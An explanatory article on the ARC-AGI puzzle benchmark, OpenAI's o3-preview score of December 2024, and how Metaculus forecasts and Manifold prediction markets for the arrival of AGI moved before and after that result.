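# How ARC-AGI breakthroughs changed forecasts of artificial general intelligence

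## The ARC-AGI test and the o3 result of December 2024

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Most people could solve the majority of its puzzles without practice, but no machine-learning method of the time seemed able to. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, that had solved 75.7% of one set of these puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had scored 5%.

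The announcement drew attention well beyond the people who work on such tests because it bore on when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of what people can do intellectually, will arrive. Forecasting websites collect estimates of the date, traders bet on it, and researchers publish predictions. GPT-4o and its predecessors are language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. People had long cited these models' low scores on ARC-AGI as evidence that they lack something general intelligence needs, and had to reexamine that argument after o3.

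*PotARCin* (2026), a paper on whether solvers can reuse the rules they infer, describes ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, as close to saturation, meaning that models' scores have little room left to rise. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, has released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3.

### A small puzzle, worked through

Each ARC-AGI-1 task has a hidden rule. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing an input and the output the rule produces from it, and must then construct the output for a new input. The task below follows a pattern that Chollet illustrated in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the test. Digits stand for colours (0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red), and a slash marks the start of a new row.

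| | Input grid | Output grid |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 2 0 0 1 | 0 0 2 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 2 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 2 1 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 2 0 / 0 1 0 |
| Test | 1 0 0 0 2 | ? |

Red moves towards blue until the two touch in all three pairs, so the answer is 1 2 0 0 0. The first pair also fits the rule "red moves two cells to the right", but red moves four cells in the second. "Red slides right until it meets blue" fits the first two pairs but fails on the third, where red moves down.

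Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 rows and 30 columns and up to ten colours, though a typical grid is about nine cells by ten. Each task has 3.3 demonstrations on average. The solver has to work out the size of the output grid as well as its contents, and one wrong cell fails the task. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and the current competition allows two.

### What Chollet wanted to measure

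Chollet objected that earlier AI tests measured skill. A developer can make a system skilled at any fixed task with enough training data or by writing the solution into the program, so a machine's strength at chess is little evidence of how it would perform at anything else. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it has had.

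ARC-AGI-1 is based on that definition. Every task has its own rule, so practice on one should help little with the next. The tasks that count towards the score should be new to both the system and its developers, a condition Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation. The tasks require only knowledge that he considers close to innate in humans: that objects hold together and persist, that agents pursue goals, and how small numbers and simple geometry work. They contain no language and require no general knowledge.

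He also gave the idea a mathematical form. Write H(s) for the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) for the length of the shortest program that produces s when it can use t for free. The generalisation difficulty of a task is then

difficulty = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution),

where "solution" is the shortest program that does well enough on the test and "training solution" is the shortest one that handles the examples perfectly. At zero, the simplest rule that fits the examples already works on the test. Take the third demonstration out of the puzzle above and the difficulty rises, because "slide right until contact" would then fit everything the solver had seen and still fail on the test grid. In the developer-aware version of the formula, the program may also use for free whatever the system contained before training began. By that measure the same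 puzzle is an easier test for a system that starts out with experience of similar puzzles.

The link between ARC puzzles and AGI was a conjecture. Chollet suggested that a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI by showing it a handful of examples, across a wide range of tasks that normally call for human reasoning. He called this highly speculative and recalled Allen Newell's mistaken hope, in 1973, that progress in computer chess would carry over to broad cognitive abilities. Anyone who changes an AGI forecast because of an ARC-AGI score is relying on some version of Chollet's conjecture, perhaps a much weaker one.

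### Four sets of tasks

A score on ARC-AGI-1 means little unless one knows which puzzles the system was tested on. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has written about the test for years, describes the different sets in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after the o3 announcement. Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand. The public training set contains 400 fairly easy tasks, which anyone may use, along with their answers, to prepare a system. The public evaluation set contains another 400 that are somewhat harder, and developers use it to check their progress. These tasks are also on the internet, so a language model may have seen them in its training data.

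The private set holds 100 tasks that only the organisers see. Competitors submit their program, which runs on the competition's servers for at most 12 hours with no internet connection. Commercial models cannot meet these conditions because they run on their owners' machines, and the organisers did not want to send the private tasks there. The organisers therefore set aside another 100 unpublished tasks, the semi-private set, for testing models such as GPT-4o and o3 over the internet.

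Comparisons with people need the same care, because the usual figure for average human performance, about 85%, comes from the public training set, the easiest of the four task sets. The organisers also chose 85% as the threshold for their grand prize, but on the much harder private set.

### Scores before o3

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version of the test, reports that the winner solved about 20% of the private set with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored 0% on the public evaluation set. Hand-built search like the winner's remained the dominant approach for another three years.

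In June 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with more than $1 million in prizes. The same month Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, got surprisingly good results from GPT-4o, which he describes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had the model write short Python programs, each a guess at the hidden rule, instead of answering directly. He collected about 5,000 programs per task and ran them on the demonstrations, whose correct outputs are known. (In the puzzle above, this check would rule out "move red two cells right" at the second demonstration.) He then showed GPT-4o the outputs of the twelve most promising programs and had it write some 3,000 corrected versions. He chose which answers to submit by majority vote among the programs that got every demonstration right.

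Greenblatt's method solved 50% of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the public evaluation set, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Before the correction step, each doubling of the number of programs per task added about 3 points. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per task.

Whether 50% was a record depended on the evaluation set. Readers on the forum LessWrong, where *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* also appeared, pointed out that an older system had scored 52% on the public evaluation set and only 34% on the private one. Chollet attributed the gap to accidental overfitting, meaning that the system's developers had tuned it too closely to the puzzles they could see. He also said that he had made the private tasks last and never matched the two sets for difficulty. Greenblatt agreed that he would not have claimed a record had he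 known. His method then took first place on the new semi-private leaderboard, and ARC Prize reported a score of 43% for a smaller run with 2,048 programs per task.

OpenAI's next step was o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This requires more test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than to train. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (September 2024) reported that the preview version of o1 solved 18% of the semi-private set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI's rival Anthropic had not built for long reasoning, solved 14% in less than a tenth of the time. The organisers concluded that AGI still needed new ideas.

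By December the full o1 had scored 32% on its high setting, according to a list by Knoop that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reproduced in *OpenAI's o3* (2024). A month later, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gave 35% in a table of semi-private scores. Knoop also put o1 Pro, a more expensive service built on the same model, at roughly 50%. His list mixes scores from different evaluation sets. It places o1-preview's 21% on the public set next to GPT-4o's 5% on the semi-private set, and it does not identify the set used for o1 Pro.

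Hybrid systems, which combine a language model with search or extra training designed for this test, as Greenblatt's did, scored higher than any of these except perhaps o1 Pro. Two days before the o3 announcement, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, had scored 53.6% on the semi-private set. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per task, kept the best ones and asked for variations on them, in imitation of natural selection. A team from MIT and Cornell scored 47.5% on the same set, partly by training a model further on each task's demonstrations just before it answered.

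*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% over the year. The leading prize entry scored 53.5%. In his report on o3, Chollet wrote that a large ensemble of the contest's low-compute entries could reach 81% on the private set, though no single team had such a system. This suggests that existing methods could, between them, already solve most of the private puzzles, and that ARC-AGI-1 was closer to being solved than the leaderboard implied.

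### The o3-preview test

Chollet published the o3 scores on the day of the announcement, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize had tested a version now called o3-preview, which OpenAI never released. OpenAI confirmed for ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that the o3 it released to customers in April 2025 is a different model. The released model scored lower on the same semi-private tasks.

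At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3-preview at two levels of effort. The system made 6 attempts, or samples, per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher one, which used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI has not explained how the system settled on an answer. As Mitchell understands it, each sample was a separate run on the same prompt, and the most frequent answer won. The published token counts are consistent with this. They work out to about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per sample at both levels, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones.

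| Model, without a hybrid system around it | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0% | no score |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 21% | 14% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 21.2% | 18% |
| o1, high setting (December 2024) | no score | 32% to 35% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 91.5% | 87.5% |

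OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set. The 87.5% run exceeded the $10,000 limit on computing costs for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, where the 75.7% run took first place. Neither run could win the grand prize, which requires open-source code and a score of 85% on the private set.

o3-preview more than doubled the score of o1 on its high setting and beat Berman's hybrid by 22 points. It did this with a very simple prompt, without the program-writing systems that Berman and Greenblatt had built by hand. Mitchell thinks 100 tasks are too few for strong conclusions, but chance errors on a set of that size are around 5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a 22-point lead.

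Lambert wrote that even people who believed the rumours about OpenAI's reasoning research would not have expected this level of success. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough but denied that o3 was AGI. With 1,024 tries at each task, the model still failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some very easy ones. Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, picked out a puzzle whose solution he saw at once. The solver has to draw lines between the single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crosses.

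### How people forecast AGI

A forecast of AGI is a set of probabilities spread over future dates. People usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, which doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people record predictions and are scored for accuracy, has run the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* since 2020. A copy of the page from February 2025 shows a median of April 2030 across 1,499 forecasters, with a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026 and another 25% assigned to dates after April 2038. A one-year shift in the median is small compared with that spread.

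Every forecast also needs a definition of AGI, and definitions differ. One criterion for this question is that a single software system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human through text, images and audio. Someone who expects such a system in 2030 may expect AI that can replace most workers to arrive much later, or sooner.

Metaculus' community prediction is a median of its members' forecasts in which recent forecasts count for more. After big news, people who update their forecasts therefore pull the median towards themselves, while those who saw no reason to change gradually count for less unless they return and confirm their forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* reports a good record, with events to which the community gives a 70% chance happening about 70% of the time. That record is based on questions whose answers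 are known. The general AI question may not have an answer for years (it formally closes in 2199), so its forecasters get no such feedback.

Prediction markets estimate probabilities through trading. A share might pay $1 if AGI arrives before 2030 and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% will buy at 30 cents, and one who thinks it is 20% will sell. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 30 cents as a probability of 30%. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria, so the two methods can be compared on one definition.

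How much a forecaster should update a forecast on new evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. For example, if a score like o3's was twice as probable in a world where AGI comes by 2030 as in one where it comes later, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the forecaster should double the odds of the earlier date. If the score was equally probable in both worlds, the ratio is 1, and even an impressive score should not change the forecast.

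Forecasters also had less reason to change their forecasts if they already expected the o3 result. Greenblatt had written in June that ARC-AGI would be one of many benchmarks that larger models would simply solve. A forecaster who agreed with him had little reason to change their forecast in December, except perhaps because of how soon the result came. Forecasters who had taken o1's September results as a sign that reasoning models would stall had more reason to change theirs.

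Any change in forecasts is hard to attribute to ARC-AGI alone, because OpenAI announced other o3 results on the same day. It reported that o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. It also reported a competitive programming rating that Lambert put at roughly the level of the top 200 people in the world. A forecast that shifted that week may have done so because of the mathematics or programming results, or because o3 came only three months after o1. This leaves open whether forecasts of AGI moved, whether the ARC-AGI result moved them, and whether they moved by a sensible amount.

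## How Metaculus forecasts for general AI moved

Metaculus runs two questions on when AGI will arrive, both opened long before the o3 announcement. On the harder one, the general AI question, the median date moved nearly two years earlier in the two months after the announcement. Most of that shift came in January and February 2025, when forecasters also had a lot of other AI news to react to. By August 2025 the median was later than it had been before the shift, but by the second half of 2026 it had moved earlier again, to November 2030.

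### What the two questions require

The general AI question is about the date on which someone publicly announces a single software system that meets four conditions. In Metaculus' original wording, the system must:

- pass the two-hour adversarial Turing test described earlier;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something comparable, from written instructions, once someone has connected it to suitable robot hardware;
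- average at least 90% on MMLU, an exam that covers a wide range of academic subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on the first attempt.

One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test and for the model car.

Metaculus later dropped the 75% minimum for each subject from the exam condition, leaving only the 90% average. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of AGI predictions from February 2025, quotes the minimum, but the copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, from March 2026, does not include it. The change is small, but forecasts made before and after it are about slightly different events.

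The weak AGI question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), has easier conditions and doesn't require a robot. The system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots. It has to score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that readers can only interpret using common sense. It has to beat three quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It also has to learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. Both questions require a single system to complete all the tasks and be able to explain its actions, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* points out.

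Neither list contains an ARC puzzle. The closest item is probably Montezuma's Revenge, because it tests how quickly a system learns something unfamiliar. Metaculus has separate questions for ARC scores, including one on the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast on that question was 96.5%, while the median date for general AI on Metaculus was still about four years away. Metaculus forecasters evidently don't treat a near-perfect ARC-AGI-2 score as a sign that general AI is close.

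The o3 result could therefore change these forecasts only indirectly, by changing what people believed about progress towards the listed conditions. In February 2025 *Forecasting AGI* reported that GPT-4o had already scored 88.7% on the exam. It estimated from o3's score on a different programming test that o3 would solve more than half of APPS, and concluded that robotics would probably be the last condition to be met. If that is right, Metaculus's date for general AI is roughly the date when a robot can build the car. Better puzzle-solving is a reason to expect that date sooner only if it also speeds up robotics or is a sign that AI in general is progressing faster.

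80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, also considers the robot condition too strict in its review of expert forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*. But it finds the definition too lenient in other ways, because a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate scientific research.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The largest change in the general AI forecast happened before o3 existed. In 2020 the median was 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The Decoder reported in 2023 that it had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in a year. From March 2023 until the o3 announcement, a period that includes the release of o1-preview in September 2024, the forecast moved back and forth between 2031 and 2033, and that range is the baseline for judging o3's effect.

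*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the median at the start and end of the following year. The table combines these figures with those from dated copies of Metaculus' pages. The middle column gives the dates by which forecasters saw a 25% and a 75% chance of general AI arriving.

| General AI question, date of reading | Median | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
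| 2023 | October 2031 | not given | The Decoder |
| 22 December 2024 | 1 January 2032 | July 2027, April 2043 | Metaculus |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | not given | Wiblin |
| 4 February 2025 | mid-2030 | December 2026, March 2039 | *Forecasting AGI* |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026, April 2038 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027, December 2041 | Metaculus |
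| 22 November 2025 | August 2033 | not given | Metaculus |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | not given | Wiblin |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| July to October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028, October 2036 | Metaculus |

Most of the exact dates in the first column are the days when someone saved a copy of a web page, and the forecast in a saved copy can be somewhat out of date. This matters most for 22 December 2024, two days after o3 was announced, because that forecast could predate the announcement. The last forecast comes from a copy saved on 26 October 2026 but could date from as early as July.

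The record for the weak AGI question is thinner.

| Weak AGI question, date of reading | Median | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025, October 2029 | Metaculus |
| 2 March 2025 | 14 October 2026 | September 2025, May 2029 | Metaculus |
| 22 November 2025 | 19 November 2027 | not given | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026, November 2029 | Metaculus |

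The two forecasts moved in the same direction each time, but the weak AGI forecast moved less. Its median date moved 13 months later between March and November 2025, while the general AI median moved more than three years later between February and November. Its first reading is from more than a month after the o3 announcement, so it can't show how the announcement affected the forecast.

Between 22 December 2024 and 22 February 2025, the median forecast for general AI moved 21 months earlier. The 25% date moved nine months earlier and the 75% date five years earlier. These changes are similar as proportions of the time remaining, which shrank by 37% for the 25% date, 27% for the median and 28% for the 75% date. This is roughly what one would expect if forecasters had come to think that everything would happen faster, so the larger shift in the 75% date doesn't necessarily mean that people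 with distant forecasts did most of the updating.

The forecast changed less than a 21-month shift might suggest. The chance of general AI before 2030 rose from about 39% to about 48%, based on a straight line drawn between the published dates.

### How much of the fall followed o3

The median fell by between six months and a year in the weeks around the o3 announcement. According to an assessment posted on LessWrong in January 2025, it fell by about a year, to mid-2031, which would put it at roughly mid-2032 before the announcement. The December copy, made two days after the announcement, shows a median of 1 January 2032. On the LessWrong account, the forecast was then about halfway through its fall to Wiblin's figure of July 2031. If the copy instead shows the forecast from before the announcement, the median fell by only about six months.

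The forecast then moved about another 15 months earlier, from July 2031 to April 2030, in January and February. Several events in those weeks could have moved it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model comparable to o1, for anyone to download. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Wiblin also lists statements by the heads of the three leading AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within two or three years.

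A one-year fall was also normal for this question. The median had varied within a two-year range since March 2023, and mid-2031 was near the early end of that range. Only in the February readings was the median clearly earlier than the range. The LessWrong assessment suggested that forecasters might have partly expected the gains from test-time compute, since step-by-step reasoning was not a new technique. Later swings were at least as large. In early 2026 the median fell by seven months in 17 days.

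o3 may have contributed more to the fall in the forecast than the dates suggest. Many people don't update a forecast the day after news breaks. They might have read about o3 over Christmas and changed their numbers in the new year, so their reaction would appear in the record as part of the January fall. DeepSeek R1 may also have mattered partly because of o3, since it confirmed that the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models worked for other companies too. Looking back a year later, Wiblin attributes the shortening of timelines in early 2025 to reasoning models in general and mentions o1 and o3 together.

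None of this shows that ARC-AGI in particular moved the forecasts. A forecaster working carefully from Metaculus' four conditions had more reason to react to OpenAI's programming result, which was directly relevant to the one on APPS exercises, than to the ARC-AGI score, which was relevant to none of them.

Metaculus users can propose factors that would affect the forecast and vote on how strong each one is. In Longterm Wiki's copy from March 2026, a Chinese war with Taiwan has 84 votes and strong American regulation of AI companies has 52. The factor closest to what ARC-AGI measures, an AI that applies its knowledge to unfamiliar situations, has one vote. This is weak evidence, because few people vote and they were voting more than a year after the o3 announcement, but it doesn't suggest that Metaculus users were watching for a breakthrough like the ones on ARC-AGI.

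The immediate effect of the whole o3 announcement seems to have been at most one year, and the share due to ARC-AGI was probably well below that. A more precise estimate isn't possible from the record.

### New forecasters, old forecasts and the passage of time

The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, for example when new forecasters join. The general AI question had 1,437 forecasters in the December copy and 1,499 in the copy from 22 February, an increase of 62. Recent forecasts count for more, so as a rule of thumb, about √n new forecasts are enough to shift the community prediction substantially on a question with n forecasters. For 1,437 forecasters, that is about 38. The newcomers alone could therefore have produced a large part of the fall.

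People who join an AGI question just after dramatic AI news are unlikely to be typical. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus' AGI forecasters are generally unusually interested in AI. Another 242 people joined between February and August 2025, when the median forecast moved more than two years later, so newcomers don't always bring the date forward. Without individual forecasts, it is impossible to tell how much of either movement came from forecasters changing their minds.

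Old forecasts can pull the community's dates earlier for a while, because someone who made a forecast in early 2025 and never updated it may still have probability on dates that have passed. This may have affected the latest weak AGI reading, whose 25% date, 23 September 2026, is more than a month before the copy was saved. Either the forecast itself dates from the summer or forecasters had left a quarter of their probability on dates that had already passed. Some of them might also believe that an existing system already qualifies and that Metaculus hasn't confirmed it yet.

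Forecasters who do keep their forecasts current have to move them later as time passes without AGI. In February 2025 the community gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving before 10 October 2026. Suppose a forecaster held that view and, by that date, had learned only that general AI hadn't arrived. The forecaster would drop the 25% and scale the remaining 75% up to 100%. The new median would be the date by which the old forecast reached 62.5%, the dropped 25% plus half of the remaining 75%. On a smooth curve through the February figures, that date is around 2033.

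The forecast of November 2030 is seven months later than the median recorded in February 2025, but more than two years earlier than the passage of time alone would imply. On balance, what forecasters learned in between made them expect general AI sooner than they otherwise would have.

The median rose by three years and seven months between February 2025 and January 2026. By the same calculation, the fact that general AI did not arrive during that time explains perhaps a year and a half of the rise. The rest needs another explanation, such as the disappointment Wiblin describes that reasoning skills carried over so poorly to everyday tasks.

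### How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

Even a forecast that moves for good reasons may predict the date poorly. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) checked Metaculus's AI forecasts against the known answers. It covered 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people, and 88 questions whose answer was a number or a date, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 people.

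The study measured the first group with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The second group needs a measure for whole distributions, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

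Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the answer is x or lower, y is the true answer, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a date question, this score equals the average Brier score of the forecast's yes-or-no predictions for every possible cutoff date. Metaculus rescaled each question's range to 0 to 1 to make the two measures comparable.

| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
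|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The community prediction is the median this section has followed. The Metaculus prediction is a second aggregate that gives more weight to forecasters with good track records and pushes the result towards 0 or 1. Both aggregates beat the baseline in both columns.

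Metaculus' score of 0.207 on the 64 yes-or-no questions is compatible with very good forecasting, though 64 questions are too few to prove it. A critic had called Metaculus' performance on AI questions close to chance, based on a subset where it scored 0.237. Metaculus replied that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets a mediocre score when the questions are uncertain. For example, someone who says 71% about events that happen 71% of the time scores about 0.206. In a simulation with the 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The CRPS result is more convincing, since by the study's estimate bad luck would turn it into a baseline score less than 0.1% of the time.

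The general AI question belongs to that second, better-performing group but is not typical of it. Many of the resolved questions were about company funding, new laws or the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus acknowledges that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The resolved questions also had much nearer deadlines. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* examines 111 AI questions with horizons from six months to a little over six years, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions still open then probably included most of the long ones. When OpenAI announced o3, the median date for general AI was seven years away and the 75% date was more than eighteen years away.

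Critics had raised this problem years before. When the general AI median stood at 2038, a commenter in the forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice?* objected that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, least of all for an event with no precedent. The accuracy study doesn't resolve this objection. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that skill at forecasting current events may not extend to distant and radically new ones. So far, only the earliest part of the forecast can be checked. It gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, which didn't happen, as should be the case for three out of four events given that probability.

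The same forum discussion pointed out an inconsistency: Metaculus users expected an eleven-year gap between weak AGI and general AI, but only about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. The latest forecasts still conflict, but less. They put weak AGI in September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28 months later, in January 2030, which is ten months before the median forecast for the first general AI system. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with roughly 1,900 for general AI. A superintelligence without a robot body would also fail the model-car test. Still, people who made both forecasts carefully would probably have noticed the conflict.

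More recent evidence suggests that forecasters have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions made in 2025 by himself and others, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions). Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the forecasts he checked came from a separate expert panel, so they don't measure Metaculus' own accuracy. They do suggest that a crowd can badly underestimate test scores even a year ahead, but they are less useful for the general AI question if its date depends on a robot that can build a model Ferrari.

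## How prediction-market prices moved

After the o3 announcement, traders on Manifold moved their expected date for AGI about a year earlier, from 2030 to 2029. By about March 2025 it was back at 2030. The expected date often moved by a year or more without comparable news. In a separate market on whether OpenAI would claim to have AGI by the end of 2025, the price was no higher around the new year than before the o3 announcement. It rose only in January, after Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

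### Manifold's market on a Turing test

Traders in Manifold's *AGI When?* market use mana (Ṁ), the site's play money, to buy shares in individual years. If an AI capable of passing a high-quality, adversarial Turing test first exists in 2030, shares in 2030 pay Ṁ1 each and shares in every other year pay nothing. The rules are still a draft and cite two models for the test, neither of which involves ARC puzzles: a Metaculus question, and a wager on the website Long Bets between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor about whether a computer will pass such a test by 2029.

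About 1,100 people have traded in this market. Total trading volume grew from Ṁ650,000 in roughly autumn 2024 to Ṁ970,000 in April 2025, but only to Ṁ1.1 million by early 2026, so trading was unusually heavy in the months around the o3 announcement. The table shows the expected year displayed at the top of the market's page, taken from saved copies of the page, traders' comments and the January 2025 LessWrong assessment mentioned earlier.

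| Date | Expected year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About autumn 2024 | 2032 | Manifold |
| Before the o3 announcement | 2030 | LessWrong assessment |
| After the o3 announcement | 2029 | LessWrong assessment |
| By mid-February 2025 | 2027, then 2029 | Comment on Manifold |
| About March 2025 | 2030 | Comment on Manifold |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Manifold |
| May 2025 | 2034 | Manifold |
| Between mid-2025 and early 2026 | 2046 | Manifold |
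| February or March 2026 | 2036 and 2038 | Manifold |

Some of these dates are estimates. The first copy must be from after September 2024, because its comments discuss o1 and an essay Altman published that month. If it is from before o3, as the trading volume suggests, the expected year had already fallen by two years when o3 was announced. Traders were already debating whether o1's "long thinking" mattered. One expected it to be very powerful, and another replied that the model's thinking was still "misguided and erratic".

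The LessWrong assessment noted that the market was fluctuating. Within two months of the o3 announcement, the expected year had moved to 2027 and then back to 2029, and a trader asked what had happened.

### Why the expected year is so unstable

Metaculus reports a median, but the year at the top of Manifold's page is a mean:

expected year = Σ (probability of year y) × y.

In spring 2025, a trader on Manifold added up the prices for 2025 through 2029 and got 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. The page showed the mean, 2031, which was later because of small bets on distant years, including a final option for 2049 or later.

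Small changes in that tail can move the mean a lot. Moving 5 percentage points of probability from 2028 to 2049 raises the mean by 0.05 × 21, or about one year, and may not change the median. The fall from 2030 to 2029 after o3 could therefore mean that most traders expected AGI a little sooner, or that a few of them had sold their shares in 2049.

The mean is also easy to mistake for the even-odds date. The Information reported in December 2025 that Manifold's traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If that figure came from *AGI When?*, it was the mean, and the even-odds date was probably earlier. In November 2025, a Manifold market on the Kurzweil–Kapor wager gave a 52% chance that an AI would pass the wager's Turing test by the end of 2029.

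The 52% figure also shows that some of the later readings are weak evidence of what traders believed. If 52% of the probability falls in 2029 or earlier, the mean can't be later than about 2038 or 2039, even with all the rest on 2049. A mean of 2046 would need about 84% of the probability on 2049 if the rest averaged 2030. Unless the price of the wager was very different when the 2046 copy was made, the two markets contradicted each other, and traders had not corrected the difference.

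In a thinly traded market, few people are ready to bet against a price that looks wrong, so a single bet can move it a long way. A trader explained this early in the life of *AGI When?*, when it lacked some of the usual trading tools. The year 2043 cost three times as much as 2042 or 2044, which no theory of AI progress would predict, and it jumped to 13% while the trader was writing. The problem continued into early 2026, when two copies of the market's Manifold page, saved on the same day with identical comments, showed different expected years, 2036 and 2038.

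Smaller markets move even more easily. In the Manifold market *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?*, one bet of Ṁ500 lowered the probability from 23% to 15%. The bet was half the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold gives new users for free.

Doubts about a market's rules also move prices. In early 2026 a trader on Manifold sold their shares in *AGI When?* and called the market fundamentally flawed, because it depends on someone organising a test and AI companies train their models not to pose as people. On that view, a later date in the market may reflect how companies train chatbots more than what the chatbots can do. In spring 2025 traders had discussed an experiment in which people judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. One trader called the result strong evidence that AI could soon pass the full test, but by May the market's expected year for AGI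 was three years later than it had been in April.

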